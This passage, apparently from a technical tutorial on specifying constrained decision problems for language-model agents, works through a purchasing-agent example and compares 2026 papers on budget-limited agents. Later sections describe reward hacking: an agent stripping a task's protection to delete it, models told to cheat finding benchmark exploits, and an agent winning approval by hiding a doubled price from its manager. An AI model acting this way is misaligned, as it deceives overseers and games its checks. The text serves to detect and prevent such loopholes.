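The 5% risk may be an average over different suppliers. Suppose the company has verified half of them, and approving a request carries a 1% risk if the supplier is verified and 9% if not. If the state records whether the supplier is verified, the agent can approve all the verified requests, which uses $0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.005$ of the budget. The remaining 0.015 covers one third of the unverified requests, because $0.5 \times 0.09 \times \tfrac13 = 0.015$. In total the agent approves two thirds of requests, and the value rises from 7.6 to 8.67.

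The benefit of recording this fact depends on the budget:

| Budget | Value without supplier status | Value with supplier status | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 6.40 | 8.00 | 1.60 |
| 0.02 | 7.60 | 8.67 | 1.07 |
| 0.05 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0 |

Knowing supplier status doesn't help when the risk budget is zero, because even verified suppliers are too risky to approve directly, or when it is 0.05, because the agent can approve everything anyway. At budgets between these, the gain from including supplier status in the state is the most the company should pay for it per request. At a budget of 0.02, for example, looking up every supplier isn't worthwhile if each lookup costs more than 1.07.

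The agent needs to randomise only for unverified suppliers. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* credits Altman's book with the general rule that a CMDP with $n$ limits has an optimal policy that randomises in at most $n$ states. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves a similar rule for long-run averages.

Companies may dislike randomness because it makes decisions hard to explain. If the state doesn't include supplier status, the best policy that never randomises is to ask every time, which has a value of 6. If it does, the agent can approve every verified request and ask about the rest, for a value of 8 and a risk of 0.005. Adding useful information to the state can therefore raise the value more than randomising without it.

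If the company does accept randomness, the designer has to specify how often the agent should randomise. The agent could choose at random once each January, with a 40% chance of approving everything that year and a 60% chance of asking about everything, or it could choose anew for each request with the same probabilities. Both policies have the same expected value and the same expected rate of unauthorised payments, so the linear program can't distinguish them. But the yearly choice would produce about five unauthorised payments per 100 requests in some years and none in others.

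The best policy also depends on how common each kind of request is. If only a quarter of requests involved verified suppliers, approving one third of the unverified requests would raise the overall risk to 0.025, and the agent could approve only 26% of the unverified requests within the budget. Because all states in a CMDP share the budget, the best action in one state can depend on how often episodes start in another, unlike in an ordinary MDP. The designer should therefore solve the problem again when the mix of requests changes.

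### Changing the tools

The next table uses the original single state and changes what the agent can do:

| Available actions | Value at a budget of 0.02 | Multiplier | Value at zero risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 7.6 | 80 | 6 |
| All three, but a quarter of questions time out | 6.7 | 110 | 4.5 |
| All three, but managers can take only half of requests | 7.0 | 200 | 3 |
| Approve and decline | 4.0 | 200 | 0 |
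| Approve only | No solution | – | No solution |

In the second row, asking is worth 4.5, as calculated in Section 8. The third row adds the limit $x_M \le 0.5$, so the agent approves 40%, asks about 50% and declines 10%. The multiplier rises to 200 because one more approval would now replace a refusal worth 0 instead of a question worth 6.

The best policy never declines while managers can answer everything, but without a manager, declining is the only action that lowers the risk. An agent that can only approve has a risk of 0.05, so the problem has no solution if the risk budget is smaller. If a designer removed declining because the agent never used it, the agent could not meet such a budget when the tool for asking managers failed.

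Short failures of that tool don't have to lower the value. Suppose it is down for 10% of requests, regardless of their risk. The agent can approve all the requests that arrive while it is down and one third of the others. It still approves 40% overall and asks about the other 60%, so the value remains 7.6. An agent whose state omitted the failure would still approve 40% at random. If it declined whenever its question failed, the value would be 7.24.

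### Changing the reward

In Section 7, the finance department scored approving, asking and declining at 2, 8 and 5, and one of the rules gave it an average floor of 6. In a CMDP, that floor is a second limit:

$$2x_A + 8x_M + 5x_D \ge 6.$$

Multiplying both sides by $-1$ gives it the same form as a cost limit. Together with the risk budget of 0.02, the floor leads to these results:

| Finance's floor | Share approved | Value to the buyer | Risk multiplier | Floor multiplier |
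|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 7.60 | 80 | 0 |
| 6 | 33% | 7.33 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 17% | 6.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Above 8 | No solution | – | – | – |

A multiplier of 0 means a slightly looser limit wouldn't help. At a floor of 6, the agent makes only 1.7 unauthorised payments per 100 requests, so raising the risk budget would change nothing. If the buyer wants more direct approvals, they have to negotiate over the floor, whose multiplier of 0.67 is the exchange rate found in Section 7.

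With the floor in place, recording supplier status no longer raises the buyer's value, because the agent can approve only a third of requests. Approving only verified suppliers would still lower the risk from 0.017 to 0.003, but the linear program's objective has the same value for any selection that stays within the risk budget. The designer can break such ties by solving a second program that minimises risk while keeping the value at 7.33.

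Without a manager, a floor of 6 is impossible to meet, because even declining every request gives finance only 5. The designer should therefore test combinations of changes as well as single changes.

### Budgets that must hold within each episode

The limits so far apply to averages. Suppose an outside search costs 3 euros and the agent has a budget of 5 euros per episode. If the budget is an average, the agent can make two searches in two thirds of episodes and one in the rest, because $\tfrac23 \times 6 + \tfrac13 \times 3 = 5$. It then spends more than 5 euros in two thirds of episodes. If the budget must hold in every episode, the agent can search only once.

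The state then has to include the remaining budget. An agent with 5 euros left can search, while one with 2 euros left can't, even if everything else is the same.

The remaining budget also matters when the agent can afford a search. Suppose a search now is worth 4, and there is a 50% chance that a search worth 10 will come up later. With 5 euros, enough for only one search, the agent should wait, because the later search is worth 5 on average. With 6 euros it can pay for both, so it should search now. A harness that blocks unaffordable searches would enforce the limit in either case, but it wouldn't determine when the agent should save its money.

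*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of problem into an ordinary MDP. It adds the remaining budget to the state, using the update rule from Section 8, and replaces the usual reward with a fixed penalty once the remaining budget falls below zero. The best policy then depends only on the original state and the remaining budget. As the penalty grows, the solution approaches that of a problem with an infinite penalty for overspending. With a finite penalty, the best policy may still risk overspending if the chance is small enough, so a harness that knows the prices should also block any call that would exceed the budget.

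This approach is useful when budgets change. Sootla and colleagues report that a policy trained with one budget can work with others, and that training with random starting budgets can produce one policy for a whole range. The approach makes the state larger, but often only slightly. In the search example, the remaining budget has only two possible values, 5 and 2.

An agent may exceed its budget even when it can see how much remains. In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) point out that a trained policy may still choose actions whose predicted cost is too high. They add a check that makes such actions less likely. For example, an action with a predicted cost of 3 and a remaining budget of 2 keeps about 37% of its original weight. The agent can still exceed its budget, and their formal limit applies only to the average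 over episodes.

A limit on the probability of overspending requires similar information. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, describe how to write it as a limit on the average of a cost that is 1 if the episode's total exceeds the spending limit and 0 otherwise. Whether a search pushes the total over the spending limit depends on earlier spending, so the state has to record that spending. When the permitted probability is small, this cost is almost always 0, and a learning algorithm learns little from it. Tangri and Calliess therefore use a stricter limit based on the mean and variance of the total, which also requires the state to include past spending.

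*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when a limit applies separately in every state, Lagrangian methods need a multiplier for each state, because a single multiplier controls only the total.

#### A fixed limit for every 100 requests

The finance department may want at most two unauthorised payments in every batch of 100 requests, not just on average. If the agent approves 40% of requests at random, about a third of batches will contain more than two unauthorised payments. The designer can treat the batch as one episode and record how many unauthorised payments the budget still allows. The agent then approves requests until two have led to unauthorised payments, and asks a manager about the rest.

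This policy never exceeds the limit, because each approval adds at most one unauthorised payment. It approves an average of 39.1 requests per batch and achieves a value of 757, compared with 760 under the average limit. The stricter guarantee lowers the value by less than half a percent.

To track its remaining budget, the agent has to be told about each unauthorised payment before it handles the next request. If the company only finds these payments in a monthly audit, the agent could use up its budget on the first day and keep approving requests.

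### Limits on facts the agent can't see

When a cost depends on a hidden fact, the agent can respond only to its belief about that fact. If $b(s)$ is the probability that it gives to environment state $s$, the expected cost of action $a$ is

$$c(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,c(s,a).$$

Suppose the agent can't be sure which suppliers are verified, because the registry has the wrong status for one in ten of each kind. The risk of approving a supplier listed as verified is then $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.09 = 0.018$. For one listed as unverified, it is 0.082. Solving the program with these risks gives:

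| Information about the supplier | Risk if listed as verified | Risk if listed as unverified | Value at a budget of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.05 | 7.60 |
| Registry with 10% errors | 0.018 | 0.082 | 8.54 |
| Registry without errors | 0.01 | 0.09 | 8.67 |

The registry provides most of the benefit even with errors, as long as the agent allows for them. If the designer treated every entry as correct, the agent would approve all the suppliers listed as verified and a third of the others. The designer would calculate a risk of exactly 0.02, but the actual risk would be 0.0227, which is over the budget.

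In longer episodes, the number of possible beliefs can grow with every observation, and the linear program soon becomes too large to solve exactly. The designer then has to group similar beliefs, as with histories in Section 4, and check the cost as well as the reward within each group.

A hard rule against unauthorised payments would still rule out every direct approval, as in Section 8, and the value would be 6. The designer could instead set a limit that the agent can check, such as approving directly only if the estimated risk is at most 2%. The agent would then approve every supplier listed as verified and ask about the others, giving a value of 8 and an actual risk of 0.009. The agent can follow this rule on every request, but the rule doesn't guarantee that every payment is authorised.

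The company can check the risk estimates against what happens later. If the estimates are right, about 18 of every 1,000 approvals with an estimated risk of 0.018 will turn out to be unauthorised. This check works only if the company finds the unauthorised payments. If its audits find only half of them, an agent that appears to be at its budget of 0.02 is really at 0.04.

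## Language model agents optimised under constraints

Five papers from 2026 optimise language model agents under explicit constraints and describe their choices in enough detail to compare. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* uses a planning method called INTENT to control an agent that pays for each tool call from a fixed budget. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (Rajput and Vogelstein, 2026) trains a coding agent that may ask the user a limited number of questions. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that answers complaints about food deliveries and should give vouchers in at most 30% of conversations. *CAPO* (Dong, Pryzant and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and searches for a better system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the model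 write safety constraints for itself before each task.

| | State | Actions | Reward | Cost | Limit | What the method changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTENT | Full history, including the budget and the tools' prices | Call a tool, or answer | A judge's score for the answer, or 0 if the run overspends | Price of each call | Hard, on every task | Which calls go through |
| Clarification agent | Conversation so far | Ask, or submit code | Share of hidden tests passed | Questions, and turns | Average per episode | The model's weights |
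| Service agent | Conversation so far | Reply, with or without a voucher | Customer satisfaction, plus a judge's score for each turn | 1 for a voucher | Average over conversations | The model's weights |
| CAPO | Whatever the existing agent reads | For the search, a new system prompt | Share of tasks completed | Requests for a human, excess tool calls, prompt length | A threshold on each average | The system prompt |
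| LCO | User's instruction and the latest observation | A tool call or a draft text | Progress on the task | Harmful side effects | Rules in words, new for each task | The instruction, and which candidate the agent uses |

All five agents read text directly instead of using a short list of facts like those in Section 4. Only INTENT includes the budget in the state, which is necessary when a limit applies to each task (Section 9).

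### Keeping every task within budget

In the main test of INTENT, each task comes with 50 credits and 20 tools, whose prices the researchers drew at random between 5 and 50. The reward for a run is

$$R = J \times \mathbb{I}(\text{total spending} \le B),$$

where $J$ is the judge's score, $B$ is the budget and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This formula alone doesn't make the limit hard. A run that overspends earns 0, but so does a run that fails, so an agent that expects to fail loses nothing by overspending. The limit is hard because the harness blocks any call that costs more than the agent has left.

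Blocking doesn't stop an agent from wasting its money on early calls. INTENT therefore estimates what the rest of the agent's plan will cost before it lets a call through. A small model trained on old logs simulates successful tool results, and the agent continues from them until it would give its answer. Another model estimates the probability $\rho_k$ that call $k$ will give the agent what it wants. If the agent retries until it succeeds, it needs $1/\rho_k$ attempts on average, so a call with price $c_k$ has an expected cost of $c_k/\rho_k$. A call normally goes through if the agent can afford it and

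$$0.5 \sum_k \frac{c_k}{\rho_k} \le \text{credits left}.$$

The 0.5 sets how much risk to accept. In one example, a user wants Google's quarterly accounts. The agent plans to buy cash flow data for 38 credits, with a success probability of 0.35, and then an income statement for 11 credits, with a probability of 0.97. The expected cost is about 120 credits. Half of that, 60, exceeds the 50-credit budget, so INTENT blocks the first call and shows the agent the estimates. The agent later finds cash flow data for 9 credits, and its new plan costs 43. Without INTENT, an agent that could see all the prices bought the 38-credit data and then a 23-credit balance sheet, overspending by 11.

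These are the percentages of tasks that each method solved within the budget, and of runs that stayed within it:

| Method | GPT-4.1 mini: solved | Within budget | GPT-5 nano: solved | Within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prices shown | 19.1 | 34.5 | 18.1 | 24.7 |
| Prices and spending shown in the text | 30.9 | 67.2 | 48.5 | 87.6 |
| Search that drops unaffordable branches | 44.9 | 100 | 57.2 | 100 |
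| Quota of calls for each tool | 46.4 | 100 | 57.7 | 100 |
| Budget tracker | 53.0 | 100 | 52.8 | 100 |
| INTENT | 63.8 | 100 | 76.0 | 100 |

Telling a model its budget clearly doesn't ensure that the model stays within it. All the methods that block unaffordable calls stay within the budget, so INTENT's contribution is to spend the money better. Much of this gain doesn't depend on INTENT's most elaborate parts. With GPT-4.1 mini, replacing the predicted probabilities with each tool's average success rate in past data still gave 62.7%, and checking only the next call instead of the whole plan gave 60.2%. However, the tools' prices were unrelated to their quality, so the test doesn't show how well INTENT chooses between a good expensive tool and a poor cheap one.

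### What an average limit delivers

Rajput and Vogelstein's agent receives programming problems whose descriptions are ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and answers questions from the original description. The researchers train a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO and, after each batch of 32 episodes, update the Lagrange multiplier much as in Section 9. The updates stop when training ends, and after that nothing enforces the budget. The results on 417 new problems were:

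| Budget | Questions per episode | Share of tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.86 | 69.0% |
| 0.5 (two runs) | 0.45 | 68.3% and 71.9% |
| 0.75 (two runs) | 0.78 and 0.72 | 76.1% and 74.8% |
| 1.0 (two runs) | 0.86 and 1.07 | 77.8% and 76.4% |

At a budget of 0.75, both runs asked fewer questions than the untrained model and passed more tests. Agents kept to lower budgets less reliably. One trained with a budget of 0.25 averaged 0.25 questions per problem on the 52 validation problems but 0.42 on the test problems. Choosing the best version from those that appear to comply on a small sample favours versions that complied by luck.

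One of the runs with a budget of 0.75 questions per episode asked 0.78. Rajput and Vogelstein count it as compliant because the excess isn't statistically significant. That is a weak standard, since the standard error is about 0.03 and the true average could be as high as 0.84. The purchasing agent would need a much larger test, because unauthorised payments are rare. If its true rate were three per 100 requests, it would still have about a one in eight chance of appearing to meet its budget of two per 100 in a test of 417 requests.

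The service agent's training adjusts the multiplier with a PID controller, a standard method from engineering that responds to the current excess, the accumulated excess and the change in the excess. Gao and colleagues tested the agent with 80 simulated customers, three times each. The easy setting has more cooperative customers than the hard one:

| Agent | Satisfaction, hard (1–5) | Vouchers, hard | Satisfaction, easy (1–5) | Vouchers, easy |
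|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.91 | 70.0% | 2.12 | 70.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, trained on example dialogues | 2.00 | 41.7% | 2.16 | 42.9% |
| 7 billion, trained under the limit | 2.74 | 30.8% | 2.82 | 34.6% |
| 14 billion, trained on example dialogues | 2.15 | 45.0% | 2.13 | 44.6% |
| 14 billion, trained under the limit | 3.05 | 27.5% | 3.21 | 28.7% |

The larger agent met the 30% limit in both settings, and the smaller one exceeded it in both. Sampling error is about 3 percentage points, so the smaller agent's 30.8% is effectively at the limit and its 34.6% is a possible violation. The same agent can have different voucher rates with different customers, so a company would have to keep measuring the rate after training, as it would with the mix of suppliers in Section 9.

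Gao and colleagues also varied the cost term for the smaller agent:

| Treatment of vouchers in training | Voucher rate | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 38.8% | 2.60 |
| One fixed penalty | 24.6% | 2.52 |
| Adjusted penalty, without the PID controller | 34.5% | Not stated |
| Adjusted penalty, with the PID controller | 30.8% | 2.74 |

The cost term clearly lowers the voucher rate. The higher satisfaction needs another explanation, because adding a limit can't raise the best achievable reward. It may be noise between training runs, or the agent without a penalty may have given up some satisfaction for better scores from the judge. Only one fixed penalty was tried, and a smaller one might have come closer to 30%.

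### Several thresholds for one prompt

CAPO's main tests use three customer service domains from *τ²-Bench*. The prompt must keep three quantities below their thresholds: requests for a human agent, tool calls beyond those in a reference solution, and the prompt's own length. Dong and colleagues keep a pool of prompts and rank them by the Lagrangian from Section 9, with a prompt's success rate as the reward and the thresholds as the budgets. One language model summarises the failures and another rewrites the prompt. The rewriter also receives the multipliers, which show how much each violation currently matters. Each round, the search updates the multipliers using the best prompts' values for the three quantities.

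The researchers tested GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 in each domain, which gives six settings:

| Method | How it combines the measures | Settings where the prompt met every threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Initial prompt | – | 1 |
| APO | Equal, fixed weights | 1 |
| GEPA | Equal, fixed weights | 1 |
| MOPO | Keeps prompts that no other prompt beats on every measure | 0 |
| CAPO, every prompt in the pool can be a parent | Adjusted multipliers | 3 |
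| CAPO, better prompts are more likely to be parents | Adjusted multipliers | 6 |

The last version of CAPO also solved more tasks than the initial prompt in four settings and the same number in one. With GPT-5.1 in the airline domain, its success rate fell from 55% to 45% as it brought the costs within their thresholds.

Some of these passes and failures were very close. In the airline domain with GPT-5-mini, CAPO's prompt scored 104.9 for excess tool calls against a threshold of 105. One MOPO prompt for the telephone domain failed only because it was about 20 characters too long, which someone could have fixed by hand. The success rates move in steps of 5 percentage points in the airline domain and 2.5 in the others, which suggests test sets of 20 and 40 tasks. Dong and colleagues say that compliance on the test set doesn't guarantee compliance on future tasks, and that prompt search doesn't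 replace hard safeguards for irreversible actions.

They also compared prompt search with training the agent itself under fixed penalties. The stricter penalties produced a 32-billion-parameter airline agent that met every threshold but solved none of its tasks. An agent can meet cost thresholds without being useful, so the designer should always report success alongside compliance.

### What the cost counts

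If the clarification agent were penalised for each message, it could put three questions in one message and receive only one penalty. Rajput and Vogelstein therefore have the simulated user count the separate requests for information in each message, and penalise the agent for each request. They also set a limit of four turns per episode, but it had no effect because the average in a training batch never exceeded 3.33. The count of requests depends on a language model's judgement, so an agent might learn to phrase two questions so that they count as one.

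The training code rescales the reward and cost signals to the same variance before combining them, so the multiplier in this system isn't the price from Section 9. A multiplier of 2, for example, doesn't mean that asking a question subtracts two units of reward. The agent uses a marker to choose between asking and answering, and the code leaves this marker out of the main training objective, which covers only the text after it. The specification assigns a cost to the decision to ask, but training changes that decision indirectly, because the same weights produce the marker and the text.

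Gao and colleagues say they aim to control operating costs, but they measure the share of conversations with a voucher. The formal action is to issue a voucher, without specifying its amount. In a sample conversation, the amount, 5 units, appears only in the agent's free-text reply. An agent could therefore meet the limit and still spend too much by offering larger vouchers. A company that wants to control spending should make the amount a typed argument and use it as the cost.

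An average can also hide individual failures, as Section 8 showed. CAPO's measure of excess tool calls goes below zero when the agent makes fewer calls than the reference solution, so short runs can offset long ones in the average. Prompt length doesn't have this problem, because it is the same on every task.

### Constraints written at run time

Wan and colleagues address what they call in-context reward hacking, in which an agent keeps using feedback during a run to improve its results and does more harm in the process. For example, an agent that rewrites tweets to get more engagement can make them more toxic. Another agent, told to delete a list of tasks, tries to remove the protection from one of them to delete it.

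LCO first prompts the model to reason about the risks of its task and write three to five specific rules, such as not deleting protected files. It adds these rules to the user's instruction. The model then generates several candidate actions or texts, combines the best ones and rewrites the weak ones. GPT-4o ranks the results, and the agent stops if every candidate breaks the rules.

| Model and method | Runs in which toxicity rose | Unsafe behaviour with tools | Helpfulness |
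|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 76.0% | 22.2% | 7.57 |
| GPT-4, prompt that puts safety first | 70.0% | 16.2% | 7.58 |
| GPT-4, LCO | 36.7% | 7.0% | 7.28 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 54.5% | 31.7% | 6.24 |
| GPT-3.5, prompt that puts safety first | 42.1% | 7.0% | 8.41 |
| GPT-3.5, LCO | 46.2% | 7.0% | 6.24 |

LCO did much better than the simple safety prompt with GPT-4, but no better with GPT-3.5. Both models are old, and GPT-4 also judged which tool use was unsafe.

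Wan and colleagues call this constrained optimisation, although their formula subtracts side effects from the reward and sets no budget. The rules also lack most of the fields that Besanson requires, including a test that a program can run. The rules can still catch risks that nobody listed in advance. For the purchasing agent, a model might well write a rule against paying a supplier whose approval has expired. It couldn't work out that the finance department accepts two unauthorised payments per 100 requests, because people decide that number. Rules written at run time can therefore add to declared constraints but can't replace them.

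### Which differences the researchers tested

| Difference | Evidence from the main experiments |
|---|---|
| Blocking unaffordable calls, or only showing prices | Tested: every blocking method stayed within budget |
| Size of the budget | Tested for INTENT and the clarification agent, and for CAPO's thresholds |
| Adjusted or fixed penalty | Tested for the service agent, with one fixed value |
| Tool prices | Tested for INTENT, with changes of up to 50% in either direction |
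| Rules written before the task, or none | Tested for LCO |
| Hard or average limit | Design choice |
| Full history or compact state | Design choice |
| Charging for questions or for turns | Design choice |
| Tools that change during a task | Not tested |

When the researchers changed the prices of useful tools, INTENT's success rate changed less than that of the agent that only saw prices. Their experiment on "new tools" is less informative than its name suggests, because it varied how much past data the planner was trained on, from one thirty-second of the logs to all of them. The tools available within a task stayed the same, except that INTENT could remove ones it rated as unlikely to work.

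Comparing these papers doesn't show whether hard or average limits are better, because the papers use different tasks, models and methods. INTENT's agent buys data, while the clarification agent asks questions about code. An average limit suits the questions because a company can tolerate a few extra in one conversation if the average is acceptable. Purchases are better suited to a hard limit, since a customer with 50 credits can't spend 61.

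### Formulation or optimiser

The best evidence for a specification would come from changing the state, action set or cost while keeping the model and method the same. These papers contain only a few such comparisons, and most are partial.

The clearest results come from LCO. With GPT-4, writing rules without the later search reduced the share of runs with rising toxicity from 76.0% to 41.7%, and adding the search reduced it to 36.7%. With GPT-3.5, the share was 47.4% with the rules alone and 55.7% with the search alone, which was slightly worse than the original model. Most of the improvement in toxicity therefore came from stating the constraints. The results on unsafe tool use are harder to interpret because the paper gives two figures for the full method with GPT-3.5, 7.0% in one table and 2.1% in another.

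INTENT provides a small test of the action set. When the researchers stopped it from removing unpromising tools, success fell from 63.8% to 62.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. Dong and colleagues tested CAPO by adding random noise to the cost measurements that control the multipliers. The retail prompt still met its thresholds when the noise was mild, but the airline and telephone prompts each broke at least one. This shows that a constrained method depends on measuring costs accurately. It doesn't show that one definition of the costs is better than another, because the definition stayed the same.

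Other results seem to depend on the optimiser. The clarification agents trained with budgets of 1.5 and 2.0 questions were almost unconstrained, because their multiplier was close to zero, but they still passed more tests than the untrained model. Rajput and Vogelstein conclude that PPO itself contributes to the accuracy gains, while the constraint controls how many questions the agent asks. In CAPO, the two versions in the table have the same objective, costs and thresholds, but one met every threshold in three settings and the other in six. The difference came from how the search chose which prompts to rewrite.

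Together, the papers give good evidence that an explicit limit, with something to enforce it or adjust the penalty for exceeding it, changes how much an agent spends, asks or gives away. They give little evidence that their particular states, actions and definitions of what counts towards the limit are better than the alternatives. Researchers could test one of these definitions directly by retraining the clarification agent with a penalty for each message instead of each question, keeping everything else the same, and counting how many questions it puts in a message. This would take little compute, since each original training run took about 11 hours on two graphics processors.

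## Checking the specification before optimisation

A designer can find many faults in a specification without training anything. The checks below need only logs, some hand-written policies and an existing model. Their order matters because later checks rely on earlier ones. For example, scoring a policy is pointless if the program parses its actions incorrectly.

### Replay logged episodes

The designer runs logged episodes through the state and action definitions. At each step, the program should build the agent state from the history, match the logged event to a declared action and predict an outcome that agrees with the log. Signs of failure are a state field that stays empty, an event that no declared action explains, or a predicted database that differs from the real one. The designer can use the same logs for the test in Section 5, which looks for equal states that need different actions.

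The designer also has to check any simulation the agent will train in. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, had language models generate 500 simulated websites. The sites averaged 12.4 defects each, and only 48.6% of the tasks were possible. Checks and repairs before training raised that share to 94.8%. Missing buttons and steps were less common than broken links or invalid data, but they were the most likely to make a task impossible. An agent fails such a task whatever it does, and the designer may wrongly blame the policy.

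The logs can't cover tools that nobody has used, so the designer has to test those with hand-written calls on a copy of the system.

### Score good, bad and idle policies

Next, the designer writes a few policies as fixed rules, including one that does nothing, and compares their scores with the stakeholders' opinions of them. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of *τ²-Bench*, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. The tasks that the empty responses passed were deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and the check required only that the database stay the same.

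Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine published reward functions they could test gave the crash a higher score. They also calculated the crash probability at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score under each function. If a successful drive scores 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, that probability is one in six, and driving scores higher on average at any lower risk. For all nine functions, the break-even probability was at least as high as the researchers' rough estimate of the crash risk for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver.

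The same calculation works for the purchasing agent. The penalty of 80 from Section 9 makes approving and asking equally good at a risk of 5%. If finance wants a manager's review once the risk reaches 2%, the penalty should be $4/0.02 = 200$.

With more episodes to compare, the designer can measure agreement. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

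$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}.$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs of episodes that the reward and a person rank the same way, $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite ways, $X$ is the number tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Suppose the buyer ranks a correct direct order first, then a correct order after a manager's review, then a refusal, and finally an order for the wrong amount. The reward from Section 6 gives these 10, 6, 0 and 0. It agrees with the buyer on five of the six pairs and ties the last two episodes, so $\sigma = 5/\sqrt{6 \times 5} = 0.91$. Individual disagreements can matter more than the coefficient, even when it is high. Here, the tie means that an agent that would otherwise refuse loses no reward by placing an order that may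 be wrong. The designer should make a failed check worth less than a refusal, and ask the buyer how much less.

In a small study by Muslimani and colleagues, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose reward functions that led to good policies 41% more often when they could see the coefficient. The study used one simple test environment.

### Confirm that some policy meets every constraint

Section 9 showed how to calculate whether a solution exists. The designer should also run a policy that is supposed to comply, because the calculation may rest on a false assumption. Zhu and colleagues similarly recommend writing an automatic solver to show that a benchmark's tasks are possible.

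For the purchasing agent, the safest policy is to ask a manager every time, but managers aren't always at work. In the sample specification by Besanson, they work from 9:00 to 18:00 on weekdays, and outside those hours the system denies an order if nobody on call can review it. Suppose a share $q$ of the agent's questions go unanswered and count as refusals, which are worth 5 to finance. Asking every time then gives finance an average of $8 - 3q$, so finance's floor of 6 can be met only if managers answer at least a third of the questions.

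### Vary the weights and budgets

The designer then changes each number within the range that the stakeholders consider plausible, solves the problem again and notes which decisions change. At a budget of 0.02, the purchasing agent's share of direct approvals stays at 40% for any buyer's score for asking between 0 and 10. But each change of 0.001 in the budget changes that share by 2 percentage points. The company should therefore spend its time on setting the budget and estimating the risk rather than on deciding whether asking should score 6 or 7.

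With a fixed penalty of 80, by contrast, the agent switches from always approving to always asking when the value of asking rises from 5.9 to 6.1.

If varying a weight within its plausible range changes a decision, the designers should discuss that decision with the stakeholders before training starts. They should also check any weight that never changes a decision, since the program may be ignoring it.

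### Search for high-reward episodes that people would reject

The last check is to look for ways to get a high reward through bad behaviour. The designer can do this without training a model, by telling an existing one to cheat. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports a test of this kind, using three frontier models on 1,860 tasks that agents carry out in a computer terminal. The models couldn't read the scoring code, but they found exploits in 409 of the task environments (22%). In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they found exploits in 47 of 89 environments.

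A language model judged these exploits, and people audited its verdicts. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) confirms exploits by running them where possible, and cites a result in which a model judge detected malicious code repairs with only 55.4% accuracy. It also cites a preregistered experiment in which leaky tests made a difference of just 0.20 points on held-out problems. An exploit is therefore a reason to fix the reward, but it doesn't prove that training would have gone wrong.

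It is a mistake to trust a reward because current agents behave well under it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) reports that several agents solved tasks honestly even though the scoring had shortcuts. Another agent, or one of these agents after more training, might use the shortcuts.

Knox and colleagues suggest a simple test for a suspicious episode. The designer edits the episode just enough to remove the bad behaviour, then scores both versions. If the bad version scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole. Reward Engine's cycle of attack and repair, described in Section 6, automates a similar search for loopholes.

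The purchasing agent could produce such an episode by asking a manager a misleading question. The agent leaves out that the price has doubled, the manager says yes, and the company pays. The payment has a valid authorisation, so the episode earns a reward of 6 and has no constraint cost. An honest question might have led to a refusal, which earns 0. The designer can close this loophole by having the harness attach the full request to every question.

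### The checks for the purchasing agent

| Test | Expected result | Fault revealed by a different result |
|---|---|---|
| Replay last month's payments | Each matches an approval or a manager's decision | There is a way to pay without the declared tools |
| Leave every request open | Every episode fails the final-state check | The check rewards doing nothing |
| Approve 100 requests | Reward of 1,000 and about five unauthorised payments, which is over budget | The cost function misses payments |
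| Ask about 100 requests | Reward of 600 and no unauthorised payments | A reward of 200 means that someone subtracted the 4 units twice |
| Order the wrong amount | Lower reward than a refusal | The reward treats a harmful mistake as harmless |
| Raise the budget from 0.02 to 0.03 | Direct approvals rise from 40% to 60% | The units are wrong, or the program ignores the limit |
| Tell a model to get a manager's approval by any means | The manager still sees the full request | The agent can earn 6 by misleading people |

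### Having language models write the specification

*A-LAMP* (Je-Gal, Yi and Lee, 2025) splits specification among several language model agents. Given a description in plain language, some extract the parameters, objective, variables and constraints, in that order. Others turn these into an MDP, write the simulated environment and training code, and correct the code when it fails to run. In the earlier stages, an agent rates its confidence in its answer, reconsiders the answer if the rating is low, and can ask a person for clarification.

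The researchers ran each task 20 times. These are the percentages of runs with a correct model, working code and a successful policy:

| Task | A-LAMP: model | Code | Policy | GPT-4o alone: model | Code | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 100 | 95 | 95 | 100 | 75 | 45 |
| Driving a car out of a valley | 100 | 100 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Scheduling a wireless network | 100 | 100 | 45 | 80 | 90 | 20 |
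| Delivering packages by drone | 80 | 95 | 45 | 35 | 55 | 10 |
| Managing stock | 100 | 55 | 30 | 65 | 5 | 5 |

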